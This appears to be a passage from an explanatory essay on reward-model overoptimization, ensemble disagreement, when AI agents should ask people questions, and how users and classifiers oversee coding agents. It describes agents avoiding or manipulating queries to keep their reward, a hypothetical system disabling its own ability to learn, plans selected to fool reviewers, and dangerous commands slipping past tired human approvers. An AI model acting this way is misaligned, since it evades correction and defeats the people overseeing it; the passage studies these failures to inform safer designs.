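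Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, each proxy's best gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Like the bound of Marklund and colleagues, the theory assumes that the learner can't infer one answer's value from another's. Real reward models can generalize between answers, but their gains still grew this slowly. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-$n$, this means that $n$ should be roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons.

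### Disagreement rises unless the optimizer penalizes it

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes. They pretrained five language models on general text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the task's data. The 25 models were about equally accurate on new examples from the same source as the training data. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time on summaries and dialogue. Models with different pretraining also scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that had chosen them.

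This doesn't show that optimization increases disagreement. Two models that are each 71.4% accurate would agree on only 59% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, so they may have disagreed a lot from the start. They might also pick different winners because several answers are almost equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues found better evidence during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five new answers to each prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak.

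Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, directly measured the spread of reward model scores. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on the choices of a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. When reinforcement learning maximized the ensemble's mean score, the variance between members almost tripled in the runs without flipped labels. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times, but it grew by only about 20% when they subtracted a penalty proportional to the variance from the mean score.

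Disagreement therefore rises when the objective doesn't penalize it, and designers can mostly prevent the rise by adding a penalty. But low disagreement is weaker evidence of quality when the optimizer has searched for it, because a search for a high mean and low variance will find both good answers and bad answers that every member overrates.

When Coste and colleagues picked the best of 12,500 answers, using an ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or 75% with flipped labels. The gold score never declined under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but it declined when they maximized the mean with flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules still needed a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimization, but a single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

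Eisenstein and colleagues got a less encouraging result with data from human raters. Ensembles beat single reward models, and those whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But all the members still shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Ensembles may have done better in the other experiment because its label errors were random flips, which affect each reward model somewhat differently, while a habit that most raters share gives every model the same bias.

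Designers can make ensemble members more different by giving them separate data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained each member on its own part of the preference data and combined the members by a worst-case rule. This beat the standard method on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They also proved that, for finite sets of prompts and answers, the result competes with any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise. Separate data make the members' sampling errors independent, but a bias in the shared starting model or in the raters still affects all of them.

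### Why disagreement can be a poor guide to error

An agent that asks people only about cases where its hypotheses disagree needs disagreement to track error closely. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using a pool of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries. Their learner could see the labels of 4,096. At each step, it drew 16 comparisons at random and asked about the one its ensemble disagreed on most. Over five runs, this was no better than asking about comparisons at random. Two other ways of choosing the questions also did no better.

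To find out why, they trained a separate model to act as the labeller, so they knew the exact probability behind every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. If both quantities were normally distributed, the tenth of cases with the most disagreement would include only about a quarter of the tenth with the largest errors. An agent that asked about the cases with the most disagreement would catch more of its worst errors than one that asked at random, but it would still miss most of them.

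The summaries came from an existing dataset, so this result doesn't show how well disagreement tracks error on answers that an optimizer has selected. Gleave and Irving also mention earlier work in which a similar method needed less data in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested. They suspect that their own ensembles did poorly because every member started from the same pretrained language model.

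Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the spread of an ensemble can depend on how the members were trained more than on what the data leave open. One result concerns linear models with more weights than examples. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover, and in all other directions each member keeps its random starting weights. The variance of the members' predictions for an input $x$ is then

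$$s^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ in the uncovered directions and $s$ is the scale of the starting weights. If the designers' prior for the true weights has a spread of $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. Doubling $s$ quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data haven't changed.

In this linear case, the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, because only the scale is wrong. Designers could fix that by adjusting how much disagreement the agent tolerates before it asks a question. But if all members start from identical weights, $s$ is zero and they agree everywhere, even where the data don't constrain their predictions. Real reward models aren't linear, but this may be part of why pretraining members differently helps.

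Training can also remove the spread in another way. Suppose developers train several networks on many simulated people, half of whom value smiles and half wellbeing, using examples that never reveal which. The plan with 20 smiles and no wellbeing is worth 20 to half of these people and 0 to the rest. A network trained to minimize its squared error will learn to predict the average, 10. Once every network predicts 10, they no longer disagree, although the plan's value to any one person is as uncertain as before.

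Young showed this collapse in ensembles of eight small networks that predicted yes-or-no labels. The usual measure of disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the uncertainty it should have measured stayed at 0.368. As with the coffee robot's one-metre paths, more data of the same kind can't reduce such uncertainty, but data from elsewhere can.

### Errors that every judge shares

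Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out which errors disagreement can reveal, even if the members represent their own uncertainty perfectly. Suppose $J$ judges, which may be reward models or language models asked to grade, each score an answer. Judge $j$'s score is the true quality $q$ plus an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s own. The mean score then contains all of $c$ and the average of the $u_j$. When we subtract the mean from each score to measure disagreement, $c$ cancels. If these parts are independent,

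$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores. For four judges whose errors each have a total variance of 1, this gives:

| Variance of the common error | Variance of each judge's own error | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
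|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

As the judges share more of their error, the ensemble gets less reliable while its members agree more. Adding judges reduces only the error that is specific to each judge. In the middle row, even an unlimited number of judges would lower the error variance of the mean only from 0.625 to 0.5. Some disagreement is also harmless. For example, if one judge gives every answer to a prompt two extra points, the winner doesn't change.

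We can't calculate the common part of the judges' errors from their scores alone. Suppose four judges give an answer 7, 8, 8 and 9. Its true quality might be 8, with errors of −1, 0, 0 and 1, or it might be 2, with errors of 5, 6, 6 and 7. In general, we can add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error without changing any score. Afrin and Shihab require only that these amounts average zero over all the answers the system might produce. To tell the two cases apart, we need outside evidence, such as a maths answer that someone can check, or an assumption about how the judges err.

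We can also mistake noise in the outside evidence for an error the judges share, because measuring every judge against the same noisy standard adds the same noise to all their measured errors. In a simulation where the error of the mean had a variance of 0.625, a standard with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two standards with independent errors corrected it to 0.623.

Independent standards for real answers are hard to find, though. Afrin and Shihab tried two large reward models from different families as standards. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must therefore be a poor standard for open-ended prompts, where people's values matter most.

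### What a search can gain from the remaining error

Suppose a search draws $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the error of the mean is light-tailed, with a variance of at most $v$, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

apart from any constant that the judges add to every answer. This is the bound from the optimizer's curse, now applied to the part of the error that averaging leaves behind. For the best of 32 answers, it gives 2.63 for a single judge with an error variance of 1, 2.08 for the four judges in the middle row of the table, and 1.86 for an unlimited number of such judges.

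A similar argument limits how much quality the search loses. Let $w$ be the winner, $b$ the answer with the highest true quality $q$, and $z$ the error of an answer's mean score. Since $w$ won, $q_w + z_w \ge q_b + z_b$, so $q_b - q_w \le z_w - z_b$. The expected loss is then at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

These bounds cover some searches that react to earlier scores, but only if each new answer's error remains centred on zero and light-tailed given the search's history. This condition fails once a search has learned which flaws raise the score, because its answers' errors are then positive on average. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that the bounds don't cover a policy in training when this happens. The bounds are therefore more useful for picking among ordinary answers than for reinforcement learning, the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

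In 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, the average results always stayed within the bounds. The loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit, so that bound is very loose. Afrin and Shihab then tried real reward models on answers from two small language models, using a separate reward model as the standard of quality. Four reward models from three families had such similar errors that they were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. These are the results for the best of 32 answers:

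| Model that wrote the answers | Judges | Overstatement | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The ensemble overestimated its choices much less, but those choices were only slightly better. Part of the difference may come from which judges were added, since the comparison covered just one group of four and one single judge.

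A more careful experiment used maths problems with checkable answers and tested every possible combination of five judges. On average, all five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. When choosing among 32 answers, the five-judge mean chose a correct answer on 10% of the test problems. On another 27%, it chose a wrong answer even though at least one of the 32 was correct. The worst-case rule and the penalty for disagreement were not reliably better than the plain mean. The model writing the answers was very weak, with only 3% of them correct, so a stronger model might give different results.

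Afrin and Shihab also tested disagreement as a way to choose training data. In each of three pairs of runs, they trained a language model on high-disagreement prompts in one run and random prompts in the other, then compared the results using a separate judge. The high-disagreement prompts had an average advantage of 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This fits the negative result of Gleave and Irving, but three pairs of runs are too few to rule out a useful benefit.

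### Why the tail of the error matters

The bound of $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ requires light-tailed errors, and the variance alone doesn't guarantee them. As the third section described, Kwa and colleagues showed that strong selection keeps working when independent errors are light-tailed and stops working when they are heavy-tailed enough. Two examples show how large the difference can be.

Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and each score is the true value plus an independent error. In the light-tailed case, the error has the same distribution as the value, so the probability density of a value $v$ and an error $e$ is proportional to $\exp(-(v^2+e^2)/2)$. A score of 10 could be all value, all error, or 5 of each. The exponent is −50 for the first two and −25 for the even split, so the even split is by far the most likely. On average, half of any score is true value, so raising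 the winning score from 10 to 100 raises the average true value from 5 to 50.

In the heavy-tailed case, suppose the density of a large error falls only as the inverse cube of its size. A plan could score 10 with an error of 10 and a true value of 0, or with an error of 5 and a true value of 5. An error of 5 is about 8 times as likely as an error of 10, but a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a true value of 0, so almost all of the score is error. For a large score $t$, the average true value is about $3/t$, which is 0.3 at a score of 10 and 0.03 at a score of 100. Selecting harder therefore makes the result worse, and its expected true value falls toward that of an average plan.

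For a tuned language model, the average is the original model's performance, so the tuning would achieve nothing. The result is ruinous only if average plans are disastrous or if the errors are larger for bad plans, as in the third section's example. Tests on ordinary data may not show which kind of tail a proxy has. An error that affects one answer in 100,000 will rarely appear in a test of a few thousand answers, but a search of a million will usually find it.

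The tail also affects how much an ensemble helps. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that a judge overrates a plan by more than 10 points is about $1/(2\times 10^2)$, or 0.5%, so a single judge would overrate about 5,000 plans in a million by that much. With four judges whose errors are independent, the mean score would be more than 10 points too high for about 1,250 plans, usually because one judge had overrated the plan by more than 40 points. The judges would disagree sharply about those plans. All four would overrate the same plan by more than 10 points in fewer than one case in a billion, so the worst-case rule prevents nearly all overratings of this size when errors are independent. If all four judges share the same error, about 5,000 plans in a million are still overrated by that much under either rule, and the judges' scores don't reveal the error because they agree.

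Gao and colleagues proved that with only independent, normally distributed errors, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. They observed a decline instead, so either some errors had heavier tails or the errors depended on what kind of answer the optimizer had reached. They think the second explanation, the extremal effect, is mainly responsible. For example, a proxy might keep rewarding longer answers after length has stopped helping. Aouad and colleagues got a good fit from a model with normally distributed values, but they fitted only the highest gold score for each proxy, so their result doesn't show what happens after the peak.

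### When every judge agrees on the winner

Suppose an agent searches a million plans and 5,110 of them get a high mean score. Of these, 100 are excellent, 5,000 are ordinary plans that one judge greatly overrates, and 10 are bad plans that all the judges overrate, so only 2% are excellent. If the agent discards the plans that the judges disagree about, 110 remain and 91% of them are excellent. Low disagreement is then strong evidence of quality if the agent picks at random from the remaining plans.

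An optimizer picks the highest score instead. If the 10 bad plans score above the 100 excellent ones, it will always choose a bad plan, and all the judges will agree on it. If they score lower, it will choose an excellent one. Agreement about the winner therefore makes a large error by a single judge unlikely, but we can't infer from it how many errors the judges share or how highly the affected plans rank. Penalizing disagreement more heavily wouldn't help in this example, because the judges agree about the bad plans.

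People can estimate how often the judges share an error by checking winners that the judges agreed on. If they check 300 at random and all are good, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such winners are bad. These checks catch only errors that people can recognize, and people would need to repeat them whenever the optimizer became stronger or started producing a different kind of plan. An agent that asks only about ambiguous inputs would never request these checks, because its hypotheses all approve of the plans.

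## Which disagreements are worth a question, and can people answer it?

An agent that asks people about ambiguous cases can still ask about the wrong ones. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind and elevation long before it asks about brains. The training data may leave all three equally open, so disagreement alone won't put the questions in a sensible order. The order seems obvious to us because we know we care far more about brains than about wind or elevation, but the system may not have that information.

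### What an answer is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer might lead the agent to a better plan. The value of a query is the score the agent expects if it chooses after hearing the answer, minus the score it expects if it chooses now:

$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_x \mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid a]\Big] - \max_x \mathbb{E}[h(x)].$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $a$ is the answer, and $h$ is the true rule, which the agent doesn't know.

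The agent in the smiles example considers hypotheses A (smiles) and B (wellbeing) equally likely. Suppose it can ask people which one is right, and they answer correctly.

| Plans available | Best expected score without asking | Score if the answer is "smiles" | Score if the answer is "wellbeing" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (6, 6), (20, 0) | 10 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 1), (6, 6), (8, 0) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
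| (1, 1), (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When (20, 0) is available, an agent that asks gets 20 half the time and 6 the other half. That averages 13, 3 more than it expects from choosing (20, 0) without asking.

The ambiguity of an agent's preferred plan is a poor guide to the value of a question. When (8, 0) is available, the agent prefers (6, 6), on which the hypotheses agree. An agent that asks only when its top-ranked plan is ambiguous would therefore skip a question worth 1 point. It would also ask a question worth nothing if (20, 10) were available, because the hypotheses would disagree about that plan by 10 points but it would be the best plan under both.

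A larger disagreement doesn't necessarily make a question more valuable either. If we replace (20, 0) with (1000, 0), the disagreement grows from 20 to 1,000, but asking is still worth only 3 points. The answer helps only if people value wellbeing, and then the agent's best alternative is (6, 6). If that alternative were (60, 60), asking would be worth 30 points. A more capable agent will often have better alternatives, while a minute of someone's time is worth about the same as before, so the agent may have more reason to ask.

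However, the agent calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs. If it is 99.9% sure that people care only about smiles, it values the question at 0.006 points, even if that belief is wrong. If all its hypotheses overrate the same bad plan, it may assign no value to asking. The calculation therefore misses common-mode errors, as does measuring disagreement.

It also doesn't solve Soares's problem unless the agent starts with sensible beliefs. If a system thinks people are as likely to care about wind as about brains, and to care as strongly, it will value both questions equally. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and notes that a system with a good model of people may already have the data to work out that brains matter more. The difficulty is designing the system to use that knowledge correctly.

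### Asking only about plans that might be best

Calculating the exact value of every possible question can take a lot of computation, because the agent has to plan again for each possible answer. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut, which is to ask only about differences between the plans that could be best. In the paper's example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It can ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best, and both pick up the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

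In general, their agent draws several reward functions from its posterior and finds the best policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty the most. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ record how often the two policies visit each state, and $r$ lists the rewards of the states, the difference is

$$(f_1 - f_2)\cdot r.$$

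States that both policies visit equally often cancel out, like the cherry.

Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Each method could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of one trained on the true reward, so lower is better.

| How the agent chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
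|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn the most about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To tell the best policies apart | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random, which is consistent with what Gleave and Irving found for language reward models. Choosing questions to distinguish between policies worked much better, although it didn't necessarily give a more accurate overall estimate of the reward.

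The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In a driving simulator, the method had only a small advantage over maximizing information about the reward. On a set of standard robot tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few. It also took about 40 hours in the corridor experiments, compared with two or three for the alternatives. All the answers came from a program with access to the true reward.

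Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may be a poor way to learn a reward that generalizes to other environments. For example, the food robot saves two questions by not asking about the pear, but it will have to ask if someone removes the wall in front of the pear.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) tested a similar idea with 22 people, who supervised a simulated car on a crowded highway. For instance, when the car got stuck behind a slower one, it could ask whether the person preferred it to slow down or overtake on the right. One version asked only when the calculated value of a query exceeded a threshold, while another asked when it was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

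The uncertain car asked an average of 10.3 questions, about 8.5 of which repeated the previous one. The car that calculated the value of its questions asked 8.2 and never repeated itself. It also kept closer to people's preferred speeds, missing them by an average of 7.9%, compared with 14.7%. On a seven-point scale, participants rated it 5.3 for asking at important moments, compared with 4.0 for the uncertain car. This is a small study of a simple choice, but it supports the idea that an agent can ask fewer questions and do better.

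Myers and colleagues value each question as if the car will never ask another, which can make an agent miss useful combinations of questions. Suppose a plan gains 10 points if people approve of two separate features and loses 10 otherwise, and each feature independently has a 50% chance of approval. Doing nothing scores 0. Even after one "yes", the plan's expected score is only 0, so neither question is worth anything alone. But asking both is worth 2.5 points, because the agent gains 10 in the quarter of cases where both answers are "yes".

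### Asking before the agent acts

Designers can also have people judge behaviour before any agent carries it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train from one group of people towards another. In the paper's training examples, either one track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to redirect harm would agree on all of these cases. The paper's method, ReQueST, looks for a case where the two would disagree, such as a train heading for a large group with a smaller one on the other track.

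ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment works, for example from random exploration. It then searches this model for four kinds of behaviour to show a person:

- behaviour that an ensemble of reward models disagrees about
- behaviour that they predict will score very well
- behaviour that they predict will score very badly
- behaviour unlike anything the person has already judged

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models learn from the labels. Showing people the highest-scoring behaviour is especially useful because it can expose bad plans that every reward model scores highly.

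In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started near the goal in training but near the trap when deployed. ReQueST identified all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected feedback only on states the agent had visited in training. They identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the trap where the agent would rarely reach it in ordinary training, so the gap is weak evidence of how much ReQueST would help elsewhere. But the test does show that people can teach an agent about a danger without the agent encountering it first.

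The answers again came from simulated users, who never get tired or misread a question. Reddy and colleagues also found that making questions informative can conflict with making them realistic. In the trap experiment, the method had to show situations that couldn't have arisen in training. In a car-racing game, it did best when it showed only feasible driving, and they note that people may find unrealistic scenes hard to interpret and label. This could be a serious problem for a strong agent, since the plans it most needs to ask about may be the hardest for people to understand.

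### When the answer would lower the agent's score

The value of a query can't be negative if asking uses no time or other resources and the agent correctly treats the answer as evidence about a fixed fact. But in some designs, the answer partly determines what the agent is trying to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show that such an agent may avoid asking.

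Their agent moves around a small grid and has to learn from its parents whether it should become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money is worth 10 points if the answer is "banker", and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 point if the answer is "doctor". Each step subtracts 0.1 points. Until the agent asks, its reward is an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards.

Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent can predict this. If it asks, it can earn at most 1 point. If it goes straight to the money without asking, it scores $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ by its own mixed reward, so it does that, but it gets −0.1 by the correct reward. An agent that treats its mother's answer as a fact to predict goes straight to the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

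The same design can lead to pointless questions. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to its mother to get an answer it has already predicted before collecting the money. It scores 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going directly to the money.

The smiles example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent scores plans by the average of A and B until someone answers its question, and then by that answer. If it predicts that the answer will be "wellbeing", asking lowers its best score from 10 to 6, so it carries out the (20, 0) plan without asking, even though it could predict that people would object. Soares describes a more extreme case, in which a system that values smiling dolls predicts that more training data would change what it values, so it removes its ability to learn.

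Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the reward it expects to learn. Preventing such a shift isn't enough. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent can first swap the rewards for winning and losing. After the swap, the agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the expected reward hasn't shifted. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. They therefore also define a stronger condition, under which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't influence.

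One way to meet this condition is to define the reward as whatever people would have written down in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that note about what people would have written, so it has no reason to avoid or manipulate questions. But Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can change while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to define much of it correctly in advance. In Yudkowsky's terms, doing so protects the target $T$ from the agent but also makes a mistake in $T$ harder to correct.

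### Questions without a settled answer

Even an agent that has an incentive to learn the answer may ask a question that people can't answer well. In the smiles example with (20, 0) available, suppose people give the wrong answer a fraction $e$ of the time. If the agent always follows their answer, the value of asking falls from 3 to $3 - 10e$, which reaches zero when they are wrong 30% of the time. If they are guessing, the agent averages 8 points, worse than the 10 it expects without asking.

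In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander raises a deeper problem, that there may be no correct answer for people to find. In the happiness surveys he describes, Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they are asked about positive emotion, and African countries when they are asked about meaning. We learn the word "happy" from cases everyone agrees on, such as a millionaire with a loving family being happier than a prisoner in constant pain. Those cases don't determine whether a Finn with a good life but few strong emotions is happier than a Costa Rican with the opposite. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier and never notice that their concepts of happiness differ slightly.

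Alexander thinks the same is true of morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but their principles recommend completely different worlds when taken to extremes. Alexander compares them to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then split up, so your choice of line doesn't matter until you pass a certain station. The split also happens within a single person, because someone whose idea of morality is to follow all the lines at once will find every final destination repugnant.

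People are in the same position as the agent. They have several rules that fit the data but diverge on extreme cases, so asking them doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The essay relies on analogies and doesn't measure how often this happens, and Alexander says it is a problem only for those who think morality depends on our own concept of it. But whichever view of morality is right, an agent could get confident-sounding answers that vary with the person or the wording.

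A person can lack a settled ranking of two extremes and still be sure that both are bad. One commenter on the essay thinks it would be evil to painlessly exterminate all sentient beings, and also evil to fill the universe with meaningless ones. Knowing that both extremes are bad is often enough for an agent, provided it asks in a way that lets people say so. Suppose someone's real rule is hypothesis C from the fourth section, which scores a plan by the lower of its smiles and wellbeing. If the agent offers only (20, 0) and (0, 20), both score 0, so the person's choice is arbitrary, and the agent may wrongly conclude that only smiles or only wellbeing matters. If it also offers (6, 6), the person picks that, and the agent learns that neither of its simple hypotheses is right.

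Another commenter thought people should steer the world away from situations in which their moral judgements stop working. An agent could help by treating the answer "I don't know" as a reason to prefer a familiar plan. People would then have fewer difficult questions to answer, but the agent would give up whatever the unfamiliar plan might have achieved, and sometimes every available plan may be unfamiliar.

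### Plans selected to win approval

Armstrong describes another reason to distrust the answers. A siren world is a possible future that looks irresistible to the people who judge it but hides something terrible. In the original thought experiment, an evil AI designs one on purpose, but a wide enough search for futures that people will approve of can find siren worlds without a designer. It will also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which contain no deliberate trap but get high ratings because of how they look. Adding a summary, an automated check and a careful inspection doesn't remove the problem, because the search then selects for futures that pass all three.

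One critic objected that a world that scores very high on appearance is no less likely to be good than one picked at random. This is correct in cases like Garrabrant's example from the third section, where the proxy and the true value keep rising together. Armstrong replied by imagining two superintelligences competing on some measure of happiness. One has a population of independently happy people, and the other has human-like puppets that it can make say or show anything. The puppets will probably score higher, since only the measure limits them. So the danger depends on whether the agent can improve a plan's appearance more easily than its substance, as with the bare smiles in the second section.

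An agent can also search for approval by asking repeatedly. Suppose it has many bad plans at the top of its ranking, and a reviewer rejects each bad plan 99% of the time. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent and the agent submits the next plan after each rejection, the chance that at least one of the first 100 gets approved is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the agent can work out what kind of plan the reviewer misjudges, it needs far fewer attempts. Designers therefore have a reason to keep questions rare besides saving people's time. A series of rejections should probably make the agent stop and reconsider its hypotheses instead of trying the next plan.

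Armstrong suggests limiting the search, for example by taking the first acceptable future or choosing among a few realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible futures. Armstrong thinks that is few enough that they probably don't include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions hands control to an AI that optimizes for approval. Where the options come from matters more than the exact number, because people can judge a plan more safely if it wasn't selected to win their approval.

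### How often deployed agents ask, and how well people answer

Many people now supervise AI agents that write and run code, which provides some evidence about both the agents' questions and the people who answer them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or seek approval (11%).

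This suggests the agent's questions track difficulty to some extent. But the study didn't measure whether the answers improved the outcome, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The percentages are approximate because another Claude model sorted the reasons into categories.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing constant approval with occasional intervention, which works only if they notice a problem before the agent does something they can't undo.

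A permission prompt is a simpler query, in which the agent asks whether it may run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This could mean that nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

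The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its agents need fewer interruptions. Still, the result is a problem for an agent that relies on asking often. If the decline comes from fatigue, each unnecessary question also makes the answers to later ones less reliable. For a command that would do 1,000 points of damage, a prompt prevents 170 points on average at the early rejection rate and only 50 at the later one.

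Companies have responded by using a second model to decide which actions need a person's attention. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its version of this mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. Questions to people have therefore become rare in ordinary coding work, mainly because software now handles most of these decisions.

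The classifier and the testers also shared some of their errors. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers rejected only 6 of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). People were therefore less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed, so asking them about those commands would have helped very little. The numbers are small, but they are what we'd expect if some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and the classifier.

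People may be better at answering larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This shows that they don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans, since a plan gives them more to object to, including matters of taste. A plan is also closer to the kind of choice that an agent uncertain about values would need to ask about.

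An agent could also save its questions for actions that people can't reverse. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked about all of them would ask roughly eight questions per thousand actions. A model made this estimate from limited context. About half of the sample was also software work, where people can often undo mistakes, and the share could be much higher for an agent that runs a laboratory or a power grid. An action that looks reversible on its own can also be part of a plan that isn't.
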